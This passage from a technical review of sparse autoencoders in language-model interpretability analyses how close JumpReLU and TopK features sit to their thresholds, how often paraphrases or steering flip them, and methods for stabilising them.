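where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Take JumpReLU and errors that average zero with a standard deviation of 0.10. The chance is 31% for B, whose margin is 0.05, and practically zero for A. For C, which is 0.02 below its threshold, the chance of wrongly calling it active is 42%.

A forecaster does not usually know the margins in advance. The average error rate can still be estimated from $p(\theta)$, the density of the feature's pre-activations at its threshold. If $\varepsilon$ is positive, the forecast wrongly calls the feature active whenever the true pre-activation is between $\theta - \varepsilon$ and $\theta$. The share of inputs in that interval is roughly its width times the density, or $p(\theta)\,\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is negative, the forecast wrongly calls the feature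 inactive whenever the true pre-activation is between $\theta$ and $\theta + |\varepsilon|$, which has a probability of about $p(\theta)\,|\varepsilon|$. Averaging over the errors gives

$$P(\text{wrong call}) \approx p(\theta)\;\mathbb{E}\,|\varepsilon|.$$

The same density appears in the gradient that Rajamanoharan and colleagues derived for training thresholds, which makes sense because raising a feature's score slightly has the same effect on whether it switches on as lowering its threshold by the same amount. No term in the training loss directly pushes scores away from the threshold, so the threshold can settle where scores are dense.

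The estimate assumes that the density is roughly constant over the width of a typical error. Near the threshold, the errors must not depend on the true score, as they would if a forecast systematically underestimated high scores. The mean error must be measured on features near their thresholds, because these may be easier or harder to predict than the rest. The threshold must also be fixed, so the formula applies to JumpReLU and to BatchTopK at inference, but not to TopK, where errors in other features' scores also affect whether a feature is predicted to switch on.

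The expected number of wrong calls on one token is the sum of every feature's chance of being called wrongly. This holds even if the features' errors aren't independent, although errors with a common cause will make the number vary more from token to token.

Some invented but plausible values show the scale. Suppose that a dictionary has 16,384 features, that the density at the threshold is 0.002 for each, and that forecasts are off by 0.5 on average. The expected number of wrong calls is

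$$16{,}384 \times 0.002 \times 0.5 \approx 16.$$

Sixteen wrong calls per token is a lot if L0 is near 67, even though the forecast would be 99.9% accurate across all features. If errors are equally likely in both directions, the forecast would miss about eight active features and add about eight inactive ones. It would share 59 features with the true active set, out of 75 that appear in either. The number of wrong calls is proportional to the mean error, so getting down to one per token would require a mean error of about 0.03.

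### How close real features are to their thresholds

Measurements by Huang and colleagues suggest that a density of 0.002 is realistic. They took a public Gemma Scope autoencoder for layer 14 of Gemma 2 9B, with about 16,000 JumpReLU features and an average L0 of 67, and recorded the margins of 9,174 active features over 148 pairs of texts. That is about 62 active features per source text. Dividing the counts by the width of each range shows how crowded the scores are at different heights:

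| Margin | Share of active features | Features per text, per unit of margin |
|---|---|---|
| up to 0.196 | 10% | 32 |
| 0.196 to 0.546 | 15% | 27 |
| 0.546 to 1.411 | 25% | 18 |
| 1.411 to 3.131 | 25% | 9 |
| 3.131 to 7.584 | 15% | 2 |
| above 7.584 | 10% | under 0.1 |

The median active feature is about 1.4 above its threshold, but scores are most concentrated right next to the threshold. Dividing 32 features per unit of margin by the number of features in the dictionary gives a density of 0.0019 per feature.

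This estimate uses only scores above the threshold. The density rises steadily as the margin shrinks, and if it keeps rising below the threshold, forecasts would wrongly mark more features as on than the simple formula predicts. The density could also be different on single tokens, because Huang and colleagues may have averaged the activations over all the tokens of a text before encoding them, as they did in their GPT-2 experiments.

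Karne's results are more reassuring. At layer 31 of Gemma 3 27B, using a sparse Gemma Scope 2 autoencoder with 16,384 features, he recorded 80,578 feature activations on the last tokens of texts, an average of 22.4 per text. The median activation was 1.67 times its feature's threshold, and only 11.6% were within 10% of the threshold. Karne concludes that the active features are genuinely engaged, not threshold noise.

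This is a fair description of the typical active feature, but it is less informative about the stability of the whole active set. An average text has 22.4 active features, and 11.6% of them, or 2.6, are within 10% of their thresholds. If scores are as dense just below the thresholds as just above them, forecasts with a mean error of 10% of the threshold would get about 2.6 features wrong per text.

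These figures omit scores just below the thresholds because the sample contains only active features. A feature at 99% of its threshold is as likely to flip as one at 101%, but only the one at 101% appears in the count. Over 99.8% of the dictionary is inactive on any one text, so even if only a very small share of inactive features are close to their thresholds, they could outnumber the active features that are.

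The ratio of a feature's value to its threshold is also an imperfect substitute for the margin. If a feature's encoder bias and threshold rise together, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect happened in Gemma 2 2B, its margin stays the same but the ratio changes. For example, if a feature has a pre-activation of 1.10 and a threshold of 1.00, adding 1 to both lowers the ratio from 1.10 to 1.05. A ratio of 1.67 could therefore correspond to quite different stability in two autoencoders.

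A better measurement would count the pre-activations in a narrow window around each threshold. The estimator that Rajamanoharan and colleagues use to train thresholds already relies on such a window, so the count would need no new method. One would then compare the resulting density with the size of the shifts caused by paraphrasing, steering or forecast errors.

### Gaps under TopK

For TopK, researchers often measure the gap between the lowest selected score and the highest rejected one. In the TopK model that Baker and Li trained without noise, the median gap was 0.0001, and the gap was at most about 0.0006 on 99% of tokens. If scores near the cut-off were randomly scattered with uniform density, the 99th percentile would be 6.6 times the median. The reported figures give a ratio of about six, so the cut-off seems to fall among closely spaced scores, with no natural break between selected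 and rejected features.

This gap is the smallest margin among the selected features, and most margins are much larger. Huang and colleagues measured both the gap and the margins in TopK autoencoders for layer 8 of GPT-2 with $k = 128$. The gap was below 0.01 on 54% of texts, but the median selected feature was about 0.88 above the cut-off. One eighth of the selected features, or 16 per text, were within 0.16 of the cut-off. A tiny gap therefore means that at least one feature could easily flip, but not that the whole active set is fragile.

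Crowding at the cut-off depends strongly on $k$. Huang and colleagues trained autoencoders with three dictionary sizes, from 3,072 to 12,288 features, and three values of $k$. The share of texts with a gap below 0.01 rose from 10% at $k = 32$ to 27% at 64 and 54% at 128, while dictionary size made almost no difference. A larger $k$ lowers the cut-off to a range where more features have similar scores. Increasing $k$ also reduced the reconstruction error in the largest dictionary from 1.35 to 0.89, so an autoencoder chosen for its accuracy will tend to have a more crowded cut-off.

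Training can widen the gap. When Huang and colleagues added a penalty on small gaps at $k = 128$, the share of gaps below 0.01 fell from 54% to 27%, but the reconstruction error quadrupled and the share of features that were ever active fell from 97% to 73%. The penalty also did not make rare features more stable under paraphrasing, so wider gaps alone are a poor training target.

### Enclosing the jump

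Formal verification asks a stricter question than an average error rate does: can any activation within a given region flip the feature? *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* uses box-shaped regions, in which each coordinate of the activation can vary independently within its own limits. Because a pre-activation is a weighted sum of the coordinates plus a bias, its exact range over a box is easy to compute. If every coordinate can move by up to $r$, the range is

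$$\pi_i(\mathbf{x}) \pm r\,\|\mathbf{w}_i\|_1,$$

where $\|\mathbf{w}_i\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the encoder direction's coordinates. A JumpReLU feature is certain not to flip if the size of its margin is greater than $r\,\|\mathbf{w}_i\|_1$.

This is a demanding standard, because a box allows all the coordinates to move in the worst direction at once. The paper built its boxes from the activations of paraphrased sentences. For a ReLU autoencoder on layer 6 of GPT-2, an average input had about 74 active features, but about 8,400 of the 24,576 features were active somewhere in the surrounding box. Most points in the box are combinations of coordinates that none of the paraphrases produced, so this count is not an estimate of how many features a real paraphrase would switch on.

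The height of the jump matters when a verifier bounds the reconstruction error. The verifier replaces each activation function with a straight line plus an error band that contains every possible output. If a ReLU feature's pre-activation ranges from −0.05 to 0.05, a band 0.025 high is enough, and the band shrinks with the range. For a JumpReLU feature with a threshold of 1.0 and a pre-activation between 0.95 and 1.05, the band has to be at least 1.0 high, because the output can be 0 or about 1 at almost the same pre-activation and no straight line stays close to both. Narrowing the range doesn't help until it excludes the threshold.

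The band's height therefore grows with the threshold, which is how the jump loosens the bounds that *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* computes for Gemma's JumpReLU autoencoders. Loose bounds mean that the verifier cannot rule out large errors, even where an attack finds none, but they do not show that the autoencoders are unfaithful.

TopK needs different treatment because its cut-off also varies over the box. The verifier computes the lowest and highest values the cut-off could take, then sorts the features into always selected, never selected and undecided. The paper tested this on layer 1 of Llama 3.2 1B, with 131,072 features and $k = 32$. When the box covered replacements of a single word with a synonym, 5,336 features were undecided. When it covered full rewrites of the sentence by a language model, 131,037 were undecided, all but 35.

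Only 32 features can be active at any one point in the box, and the verifier uses this limit to keep its bounds useful. For single synonyms, the guaranteed maximum error in any coordinate of the reconstruction was 0.225 for the median sentence, about four times the largest error that an attack found. For full rewrites it was 1.935, about ten times the largest error found.

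## How often a change of wording switches features off

A verifier's box contains many activations that no real sentence would produce. Huang and colleagues instead paraphrased real texts and counted the features that switched off. Their September 2026 study mostly concerns TopK autoencoders they trained on GPT-2. They also tested a public JumpReLU autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B, where a paraphrase switched off about a quarter of the active features.

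### The paraphrase test

Huang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rewrite 150 short texts twice each, changing the words and sentence structure but keeping the meaning and approximate length. They reviewed the results by hand and kept 295 pairs, using 148 for evaluation and the rest for training experiments.

Huang and colleagues ran up to 64 tokens of each text through GPT-2 small and averaged the residual stream at layer 8 over those tokens to get a single vector. They encoded the vectors for the original and its paraphrase, then compared the two sets of active features. They measured how often a feature that is active on an original is also active on its paraphrase, which is a version of the sensitivity that Tian and colleagues introduced.

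The study reports sensitivity separately for rare, medium and common features. "Rare" means active on 0.5% to 5% of a large sample of activations. In a dictionary of 12,288 features, about 2,600 fell in this range, and only 24 were active at least half the time. Nearly three-quarters of the features that ever activated were active on less than 0.5% of the sample and are excluded from the averages. The "rare" features are therefore among roughly the most frequent quarter of those that ever activated.

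### Raising k

Designers often increase the dictionary size and $k$ together. When Huang and colleagues went from 3,072 features with $k=32$ to 12,288 features with $k=128$, the sensitivity of rare features fell from 0.650 to 0.585, while that of common features fell less, from 0.998 to 0.956. To separate the effects of dictionary size and $k$, they trained autoencoders with every combination of three dictionary sizes and three values of $k$, using three random seeds for each. The table gives the average sensitivity of rare features for each dictionary size and each value of $k$.

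| What varies | Lowest | Middle | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| $k$: 32, 64, 128 | 0.645 | 0.591 | 0.497 |
| Dictionary size: 3,072, 6,144, 12,288 | 0.575 | 0.589 | 0.570 |

Raising $k$ from 32 to 128 cost 14.8 percentage points, while dictionary size made a difference of about two.

Tian and colleagues found instead that sensitivity rose slightly with L0, but the two tests start from different texts. Tian and colleagues took 10 of the 15 examples for each feature from its strongest activations, and a more lenient cut-off makes it easier for a feature to be active on similar texts. Huang and colleagues counted every original on which a feature was active, however weakly. A higher $k$ includes weak activations that a lower $k$ would exclude, and paraphrasing removes weak activations most easily. Part of the 14.8-point fall may therefore come from adding weak activations to the average, rather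 than from strong ones becoming less stable.

It is also possible that 128 features are too many for this layer. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that features start to mix concepts when L0 is too high, and a mixed feature could easily respond differently to a paraphrase. The frequent shortage of positive scores at large $k$ fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

The direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its size. For the same baseline autoencoder, with 12,288 features and $k=128$, the paper gives the sensitivity of rare features as 0.585 in one table and 0.454 in another, a difference almost as large as the whole effect of $k$. Sensitivity also fell as the autoencoder trained, from 0.793 after 200,000 tokens to 0.748 after a million and 0.585 after 10 million. Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained their JumpReLU autoencoders on 8 billion tokens, and nobody knows whether the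 decline would continue over that much training.

### Which features switch off

Huang and colleagues attribute the losses to small margins. They sorted 37,756 cases of a selected feature into eight equal groups by the feature's margin on the original text. Rank 1 is the highest score, and the cut-off comes after rank 128.

| Margin on the original | Switched off | Average rank, original | Average rank, paraphrase |
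|---|---|---|---|
| up to 0.156 | 94.1% | 120 | 156 |
| 0.156 to 0.337 | 89.6% | 104 | 133 |
| 0.337 to 0.561 | 83.0% | 88 | 120 |
| 0.561 to 0.875 | 67.7% | 72 | 99 |
| 0.875 to 1.31 | 44.7% | 56 | 80 |
| 1.31 to 2.1 | 20.3% | 41 | 57 |
| 2.1 to 4.47 | 8.0% | 26 | 38 |
| above 4.47 | 0.6% | 10 | 13 |

Across all eight groups, about 51% of the features switched off. The share fell steadily as the margin grew. The margin predicted which features switched off with an AUC of 0.728, where chance would give 0.5. At six other layers of GPT-2, the AUC was between 0.747 and 0.850.

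The table probably makes the relation look steeper than it is. Its 37,756 cases come to almost exactly 128 for each of the 295 pairs, so it seems to include every selected feature, even those with negative scores on the original. ReLU had already set those features to zero, so a change of wording could not switch them off. They would all be near the cut-off and would raise the rates there. A rough calculation from the table gives an AUC of about 0.90, well above the reported 0.728, which also suggests that the two analyses used different cases.

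Competition between features can't explain all the losses either. In the fourth group, the features' average rank on the paraphrase was 99, inside the top 128, yet two-thirds of them switched off. Most of these probably stayed in the top 128 but scored zero or less, so other features didn't displace them.

A feature's own margin seems to be a good guide to whether it will switch off, but crowding at the cut-off seems to be a poor guide to how many features will. Huang and colleagues argue that a crowded cut-off makes rare features unreliable, and the share of texts with a gap below 0.01 at the cut-off does rise with $k$ while sensitivity falls. But during training both fell, with the share of crowded texts dropping from 66.5% at 200,000 tokens to 54.0% at 10 million. Crowding and sensitivity were also both higher in a TopK autoencoder for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 1.5B, which had a gap below 0.01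 on 74.4% of texts and a sensitivity of 0.929 for rare features, than in one for Gemma 2 9B, which had 18.6% and 0.647. Different models have scores on different scales, so 0.01 doesn't mean the same thing in each, and Huang and colleagues warn against comparing them directly.

### The same test with learned thresholds

The JumpReLU check is more relevant to autoencoders in current use. It uses the 9,174 active features whose margins gave the earlier density estimate for Gemma 2 9B, and the table shows how many of them a paraphrase switched off. The last column is calculated from the others.

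| Margin on the original | Cases | Switched off | Average margin, original → paraphrase | Share of all losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 to 0.196 | 918 | 61.8% | 0.096 → −0.338 | 26% |
| 0.196 to 0.546 | 1,376 | 48.5% | 0.365 → −0.019 | 30% |
| 0.546 to 1.411 | 2,292 | 28.6% | 0.935 → 0.544 | 30% |
| 1.411 to 3.131 | 2,294 | 11.3% | 2.131 → 1.678 | 12% |
| 3.131 to 7.584 | 1,376 | 3.8% | 4.696 → 3.954 | 2% |
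| 7.584 to 141.85 | 918 | 1.5% | 16.463 → 15.496 | 1% |

Across all groups, about 24% of the active features switched off, or 15 of the 62 on an average text. Margin again predicts which features switch off, but only a quarter of those that did were among the tenth of features closest to their thresholds. Most had a moderate margin.

A paraphrase can switch off a feature even when its score is not very close to the threshold, because paraphrasing shifts scores a long way. If the shifts are roughly normally distributed, the drop rates and average margins in the table imply a standard deviation of about 1 for features with margins below 1.4, and more for stronger features. The median margin is also about 1.4, so a typical shift is not much smaller than a typical margin.

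The average margin also falls, by about 0.4 in each of the four lowest groups. Some of this fall is a selection effect, because the sample includes only features that are active on the original, and so favours those whose scores happened to be high there. If Huang and colleagues had started from the paraphrases, they would presumably have found other features that were active on the paraphrase and inactive on the original.

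Their count leaves out features that the paraphrase switches on. If an average paraphrase activates 62 features, as the original does, then 15 new features replace the 15 that switched off. The two texts then share 47 of the 77 features active on either, an overlap of 0.61.

Karne measured this overlap directly and got nearly the same result. Across the layers of Gemma 3 27B, English sentences and their paraphrases had an average overlap of 0.63, which corresponds to losing about 23% of the active features. He used a different model, different autoencoders and different paraphrases, and he read the activation at the last token instead of averaging. The JumpReLU check covers only one autoencoder, but Karne's result makes it unlikely that the 24% is specific to that autoencoder.

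The figure varies, though. Karne found an overlap of 0.4 to 0.6, depending on the layer, in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, using autoencoders trained with TopK and then converted to JumpReLU. By the same arithmetic, a paraphrase switches off 25% to 43% of the active features in that model. Overlap was also lower when he used a dictionary 16 times as large for Gemma 3 27B.

### Whether a flip is a mistake

Some features respond to particular words, and these should switch off when a paraphrase removes those words, even though the meaning stays the same. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, a sentence about the Korean band BIGBANG, "transcends language" became "surpasses language barriers", and a rare feature fell from 128th place to 155th. That drop is correct if the feature responds to the word "transcends", but not if it responds to music that crosses borders. The example doesn't include a description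 of the feature, so we can't tell which it is.

Features of this kind are common. Even among the candidates for Karne's label test, which had to be active in both English and Russian, a language model classified 27% of the labels as describing surface form, such as spelling, formatting or particular tokens. Huang and colleagues accept the point and treat sensitivity as a test of reliability, not as a measure of whether a feature represents the text correctly, so neither the 24% nor the 51% is an error rate.

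The averaging is a bigger problem for the GPT-2 results. A feature's score on an averaged vector is the average of its scores on the separate tokens. Suppose a text has 20 tokens and a feature has a threshold of 1.0. If the feature scores 12 on one token and −0.2 on each of the others, its average is 0.41, so it is inactive on the averaged vector even though it is strongly active on one token. A feature that scores 1.5 on every token stays active. Averaging therefore favours features that respond to the whole text, such as its topic or style, over features that respond to a single word. Adding a few filler words can also switch a feature off by lowering its average. The autoencoders had also been trained to reconstruct single tokens, not averages.

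Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that 97% of the variance in GPT-2's mid-layer activations lies along one direction. This is because a few coordinates take extremely large values at a few token positions. If an average includes such a token, a slightly longer paraphrase gives that token less weight, which could shift many scores at once for reasons unrelated to meaning.

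One of Huang and colleagues' control tests suggests that the averaged vectors blur texts together. Rare features that were active on an original text were also active on a paraphrase of an unrelated text 45% of the time, compared with 69% on the true paraphrase. The 45% is high for features that are active on at most 5% of activations in general. In Karne's experiment, which used last tokens, features that had been active on a sentence were active on unrelated sentences 4% to 23% of the time.

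Karne also tried averaging activations across tokens, which left the order of his main results unchanged. But the averages varied erratically from layer to layer, and only last-token activations clearly separated related texts from unrelated ones. *One Language, Two Scripts* (2026), which compares active sets in five Gemma models, uses last tokens for a similar reason. Repeating the GPT-2 study with last-token activations would take little compute and would show how much of the instability comes from averaging.

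Harmless changes other than paraphrasing also affect features. Mei and Ma (2026), in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared several such changes across 27 public autoencoders for eight language models, always reading the activation at the same words of the prompt. In all 27, adding irrelevant context or a formatting wrapper changed features more than editing punctuation or single words did. They measured how far feature values moved, not how many features switched on or off.

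Mei and Ma's results also suggest that these shifts are partly systematic. They picked the features that had changed most consistently under one set of variants and tested them on new variants. These features moved in the expected direction 95% of the time, compared with 76% for features chosen at random from the same pool of strongly changing ones. So for at least some features, one could learn from a few examples which way a given kind of rewording will move the score.

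In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) found that tiny, deliberately chosen edits to a text can substantially change which features are active while barely changing the language model's own activations.

### Training features to keep their place

Huang and colleagues tried to reduce these losses by enlarging the margins. The penalty on small margins that quadrupled the reconstruction error also lowered the sensitivity of rare features from 0.585 to 0.428. Milder versions, which acted on a narrow band of scores or only on rare features, changed sensitivity by less than three points in either direction. A larger margin on the original text does not guarantee that the same features will score highest after a paraphrase.

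Their own method, pairwise rank stabilization, works on the order of the scores instead. With the settings they chose, each training step goes as follows:

1. Compute the usual reconstruction error on single-token activations.
2. Take the averaged vectors of a text and its paraphrase, and list the features that are active on the original.
3. On the paraphrase, find the eight features just below the cut-off, which are those ranked 129th to 136th when $k=128$.
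4. Combine the scores $a_j$ of these eight competitors into one number,
$$B = \log\Big(\tfrac{1}{8}\sum_{j} e^{a_j}\Big),$$
which lies between their average and their maximum.
5. Give each feature $i$ on the list a penalty of $\max\big(0,\ 0.01-(a_i-B)\big)$, where $a_i$ is its score on the paraphrase. The penalty is zero once the feature beats $B$ by at least 0.01.
6. Average the penalties, multiply by 0.004, add the result to the reconstruction error and update the autoencoder.

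Suppose all eight competitors score 0.50 on the paraphrase, so $B$ is 0.50. A feature from the original that now scores 0.42 gets a penalty of 0.09, and one that scores 0.55 gets none. Training then raises the score of the penalized feature and lowers the competitors' scores until the feature scores higher than they do.

On the validation pairs, the sensitivity of rare features rose from 0.585 to 0.707. Huang and colleagues had used these pairs to choose the settings, so they repeated the test on 1,712 new pairs from 856 texts. Sensitivity on the new pairs rose from 0.467 to 0.555, a gain of 8.8 points. The reconstruction error went up by about 1%, and the share of features that were ever active stayed at 97%. All sixteen combinations of settings they tried raised sensitivity on the validation pairs, by 4.9 to 12.3 points. A simpler method, which trains the two active sets to agree overall,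 raised it by 7.1 points on those pairs, so the focus on the cut-off accounts for less than half of the improvement there.

It is doubtful how much of this is a gain in reliability. Huang and colleagues repeated the control test with unrelated texts after the repair:

| Rare features active on the original are also active on | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| its own paraphrase | 69.0% | 75.5% |
| a paraphrase of an unrelated text | 45.2% | 50.7% |

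The difference between the two rows grew by only one point, from 23.8 to 24.8, so most of the improvement seems to come from features that are active on more texts of every kind. A feature that was always active would have perfect sensitivity but would be useless for telling texts apart. Huang and colleagues also mention an audit in which false positives on unrelated text stayed low, which is hard to reconcile with this table.

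The method did not carry over well to other models. On Qwen2.5 1.5B it raised the sensitivity of rare features from 0.929 to 0.946. On Gemma 2 9B, with TopK autoencoders of 65,536 features, sensitivity went from 0.647 to 0.639, a change within the noise. Huang and colleagues suggest that the Gemma cut-off was not crowded enough for the method to help much, and point out that only about half of that dictionary was ever active. But more than a third of the rare features still switched off under paraphrase there, so crowding at the cut-off was evidently not the main reason for those losses.

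### Learned thresholds remain unrepaired

Pairwise rank stabilization depends on a ranking, and JumpReLU has none. Huang and colleagues say that a repair for learned thresholds would have to stabilise each feature's distance from its own threshold, and they leave its design open. The direct counterpart of their penalty would be

$$\max\big(0,\ \gamma-(\pi_i(\mathbf{x}')-\theta_i)\big)$$

for every feature that is active on the original, where $\mathbf{x}'$ is the activation for the paraphrase and $\gamma$ is the margin that training should aim for.

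The JumpReLU version would be easier to satisfy in an unhelpful way because, unlike TopK, JumpReLU doesn't cap the number of active features. Training could reduce the penalty by lowering thresholds or raising encoder biases across the whole dictionary, and only the sparsity penalty would counteract this. Even the TopK version made rare features more active on unrelated texts, so anyone who tries the JumpReLU version would need to measure activity on unrelated texts as well as sensitivity.

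No repair of this kind seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Mei and Ma identify the features that change most consistently but do not modify the autoencoders. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, Li (2026) uses margins to predict which features will enter or leave a TopK active set after an intervention, but also does not change training.

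## What an intervention does to a feature's score

In steering, the experimenter chooses how to shift the activation, whereas nobody chooses the shift that a paraphrase causes. The effect of a steering shift on every feature's score at the same layer therefore follows from the encoder weights alone.

### Steering at the same layer

When steering adds $\alpha\,\mathbf{d}$ to the activation $\mathbf{x}$, the pre-activation of feature $j$, with encoder direction $\mathbf{w}_j$ and bias $b_j$, becomes

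$$\pi_j(\mathbf{x}+\alpha\mathbf{d}) = \mathbf{w}_j\cdot(\mathbf{x}+\alpha\mathbf{d}) + b_j = \pi_j(\mathbf{x}) + \alpha\,\mathbf{w}_j\cdot\mathbf{d}.$$

The shift is the same on every input. Whether it flips the feature depends on the input, because a JumpReLU feature is active afterwards only if

$$\pi_j(\mathbf{x}) + \alpha\,\mathbf{w}_j\cdot\mathbf{d} > \theta_j.$$

The four features from the earlier example all have a threshold of 1.0. Suppose we steer along D's decoder direction with $\alpha = 0.5$, and this direction has dot products of −0.1, −0.2, 0.05 and 1.0 with the encoder directions of A, B, C and D. The last column gives the $\alpha$ at which each feature switches on or off, which is the size of its margin divided by the size of its dot product.

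| Feature | Dot product | Score | Value | Flips at α = |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.1 | 2.10 → 2.05 | 2.10 → 2.05 | 11 |
| B | −0.2 | 1.05 → 0.95 | 1.05 → 0 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.98 → 1.005 | 0 → 1.005 | 0.40 |
| D | 1.0 | 0.20 → 0.70 | 0 → 0 | 0.80 |

B switches off, C switches on, and D, the feature the experimenter wanted to strengthen, stays inactive. The model still receives half a unit of D's decoder direction and may respond to it, even though D would be inactive in an autoencoder run on the steered activation.

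C has the smallest dot product of the four but switches on before D because it starts only 0.02 below its threshold. The sign of $\alpha$ also matters. With $\alpha = -0.5$, the scores become 2.15, 1.15, 0.955 and −0.30, and no feature switches on or off.

The same formula applies to clamping and ablation, with the size of the edit in place of $\alpha$. D's current value is zero, so clamping it at 1.5 adds 1.5 times its decoder direction. D's score then rises from 0.20 to 1.70, overshooting the target by the initial 0.20, which was below the threshold and so didn't count toward D's value. Clamping D at 0.6 raises its score to only 0.80, so D remains inactive.

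Ablation can fail in a similar way. If A's encoder and decoder directions have a dot product of 1, ablating A lowers its score from 2.10 to zero. If the dot product is 0.5, the score falls to 1.05 and A stays active.

### How large real steering shifts are

Steering coefficients in practice are often large. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) scales them to the average length of the activations at the steered layer. The largest coefficient is 1,000 in a Qwen model with an average length of about 1,577, 400 in a Gemma model with an average of 772, and 10 in a Llama model with an average of 35. The largest shifts are therefore 29% to 63% of the average activation length.

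A shift of that size can flip features that have little to do with the steering direction. In 2,500 dimensions, the cosine between two unrelated directions is typically about 0.02, so a shift of length 400 changes an unrelated feature's score by about 8 if its encoder direction has length one. The median active feature in Huang and colleagues' Gemma 2 9B autoencoder was only about 1.4 above its threshold. The two autoencoders may have different scales, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that large steering shifts may also change which unrelated features are active.

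Steering a feature shifts the scores of related features more than those of unrelated ones. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) describes how steering one feature also activates others with similar decoder directions. If these neighbours promote the same behaviour, a smaller $\alpha$ is enough to produce it, whereas a feature with no close neighbours needs a larger $\alpha$. Decoder similarity only partly predicts which neighbours switch on, because the shift in a neighbour's score depends on its encoder direction, and a neighbour far below its threshold can stay inactive even after a large shift.

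### Why a gradient forecast misses B and C

At the same layer, anyone can compute the new scores exactly. Researchers who want to forecast many interventions across a whole model usually rely on gradients instead. They find how fast each feature's value changes as $\alpha$ starts to rise from zero, and extend that slope in a straight line. For JumpReLU the slope is

$$\frac{\partial f_j}{\partial \alpha} = \begin{cases} \mathbf{w}_j\cdot\mathbf{d} & \text{if } \pi_j > \theta_j, \\ 0 & \text{if } \pi_j < \theta_j. \end{cases}$$

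A feature's value changes one for one with its score while the feature is active, and doesn't change with it while the feature is inactive. These slopes give no information about the jump in value between the two states.

| Feature | Forecast change in value | True change |
|---|---|---|
| A | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| B | −0.10 | −1.05 |
| C | 0 | 1.005 |
| D | 0 | 0 |

If we treat the four changes as one vector, the forecast's error has length 1.38. Forecasting no change would give an error of 1.45, so the gradient hardly helps here.

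The forecast for D is correct only because $\alpha$ is small. At $\alpha = 0.9$, D's value would be 1.10, but the forecast would still be zero. B's forecast of 0.95 is a sign of error because it lies below the threshold, where JumpReLU never outputs a nonzero value. C's forecast gives no such sign, because the slope is zero whether a feature is just below its threshold or far below it.

Recomputing the slope at many points between $\alpha = 0$ and 0.5 and adding up the small changes does not remove the error. B's slope is −0.2 until B switches off at 0.25 and zero afterwards, so its changes add up to −0.05. C's slope is zero until C switches on at 0.4 and 0.05 afterwards, so its changes add up to 0.005. Both totals miss the true change by exactly 1.0, the height of the jump, however small the steps are.

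The errors don't average out over many inputs either. If a feature's score shifts by a small amount $s$ on every input, its average value changes by approximately

$$s\,\big(P(\pi_j > \theta_j) + \theta_j\,p_j(\theta_j)\big),$$

where $p_j(\theta_j)$ is the density of scores at the threshold, which also sets the error rate derived earlier. The gradient forecast contains only the first term. In the Gemma 2 9B autoencoder, the average feature was active on about 0.38% of texts, and the density was about 0.0019. The missing term is then about half the threshold times the included one, so at a threshold of 2 the forecast would miss half of the average change.

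The remedy is to forecast the score of every feature, active or not, and then apply the thresholds. At the layer of the intervention, this gives the exact set of active features. Li uses the same idea to forecast the active set of a TopK autoencoder one layer later, where the shifts are no longer known exactly.

### How the shift changes on the way to a later layer

One layer later, the steering vector $\mathbf{v} = \alpha\mathbf{d}$ is still in the residual stream, but the layer's attention and MLP have also responded to it. The score of a downstream feature $j$ therefore changes by

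$$\Delta\pi_j = \mathbf{w}_j\cdot\mathbf{v} + \mathbf{w}_j\cdot\Delta\mathrm{Attn} + \mathbf{w}_j\cdot\Delta\mathrm{MLP}.$$

The first term is the same as before, but the other two depend on the input. Attention can carry the shift to later tokens, and the shift can change which tokens attention reads from. The MLP passes the shift through neurons with nonlinear responses.

The model also normalises the residual stream before each of these two parts, roughly by dividing it by its length. Suppose an activation has length 100 and steering adds a perpendicular vector of length 50. The new length is 111.8, so the original activation reaches the MLP at 89% of its former strength. An autoencoder trained on the MLP's input could have a feature with no bias, a score of 1.05 and an encoder direction perpendicular to the steering vector. Its score would fall to 0.94, below a threshold of 1.0, even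 though the dot product in the steering formula is zero.

For small shifts, the Jacobian $\mathbf{J}$ summarises all these effects. It is the matrix of slopes that relate each coordinate of the earlier activation to each coordinate of the later one, and it gives the first-order forecast

$$\Delta\pi_j \approx \alpha\,\mathbf{w}_j^{\mathsf{T}}\mathbf{J}\,\mathbf{d}.$$

This forecast is exact if the model responds in a straight line along the whole shift. Otherwise, Li proves that its error is at most

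$$\tfrac12\,\|\mathbf{w}_j\|\,L\,\|\mathbf{v}\|^2,$$

where $L$ limits how fast the Jacobian changes along the way. The forecast shift grows in proportion to $\alpha$, but the possible error grows with its square.

For example, a JumpReLU feature might start 0.2 below its threshold and have a forecast shift of 0.3, with a possible error of 0.05, at $\alpha = 1$. Its forecast margin is then 0.1, which is more than the possible error, so it is certain to switch on. At $\alpha = 8$ the forecast margin is 2.2 but the possible error is 3.2, so the forecast no longer guarantees that the feature is active, even though it puts the feature much further past its threshold.

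In steering experiments by Guo and colleagues, first-order forecasts likewise matched the measured effects of small shifts and became less accurate for large ones.

### Jacobian autoencoders

Curvature and thresholds can both spoil a forecast, and one experiment separates them fairly well for a single MLP. Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, trained pairs of TopK autoencoders on the input and output of MLPs in Pythia, a family of small language models. They wanted each output feature to depend on only a few input features. Besides the two reconstruction errors, the training loss therefore includes a penalty on the slopes between features:

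$$\frac{\lambda}{k^2}\sum_{i,j}\left|\frac{\partial f^{\text{out}}_i}{\partial f^{\text{in}}_j}\right|.$$

With $k = 32$, at most 32 × 32 = 1,024 slopes on a token are non-zero, because the slope is zero whenever either feature is inactive. Computing the zero slopes as well would bring the total to about a trillion per training batch.

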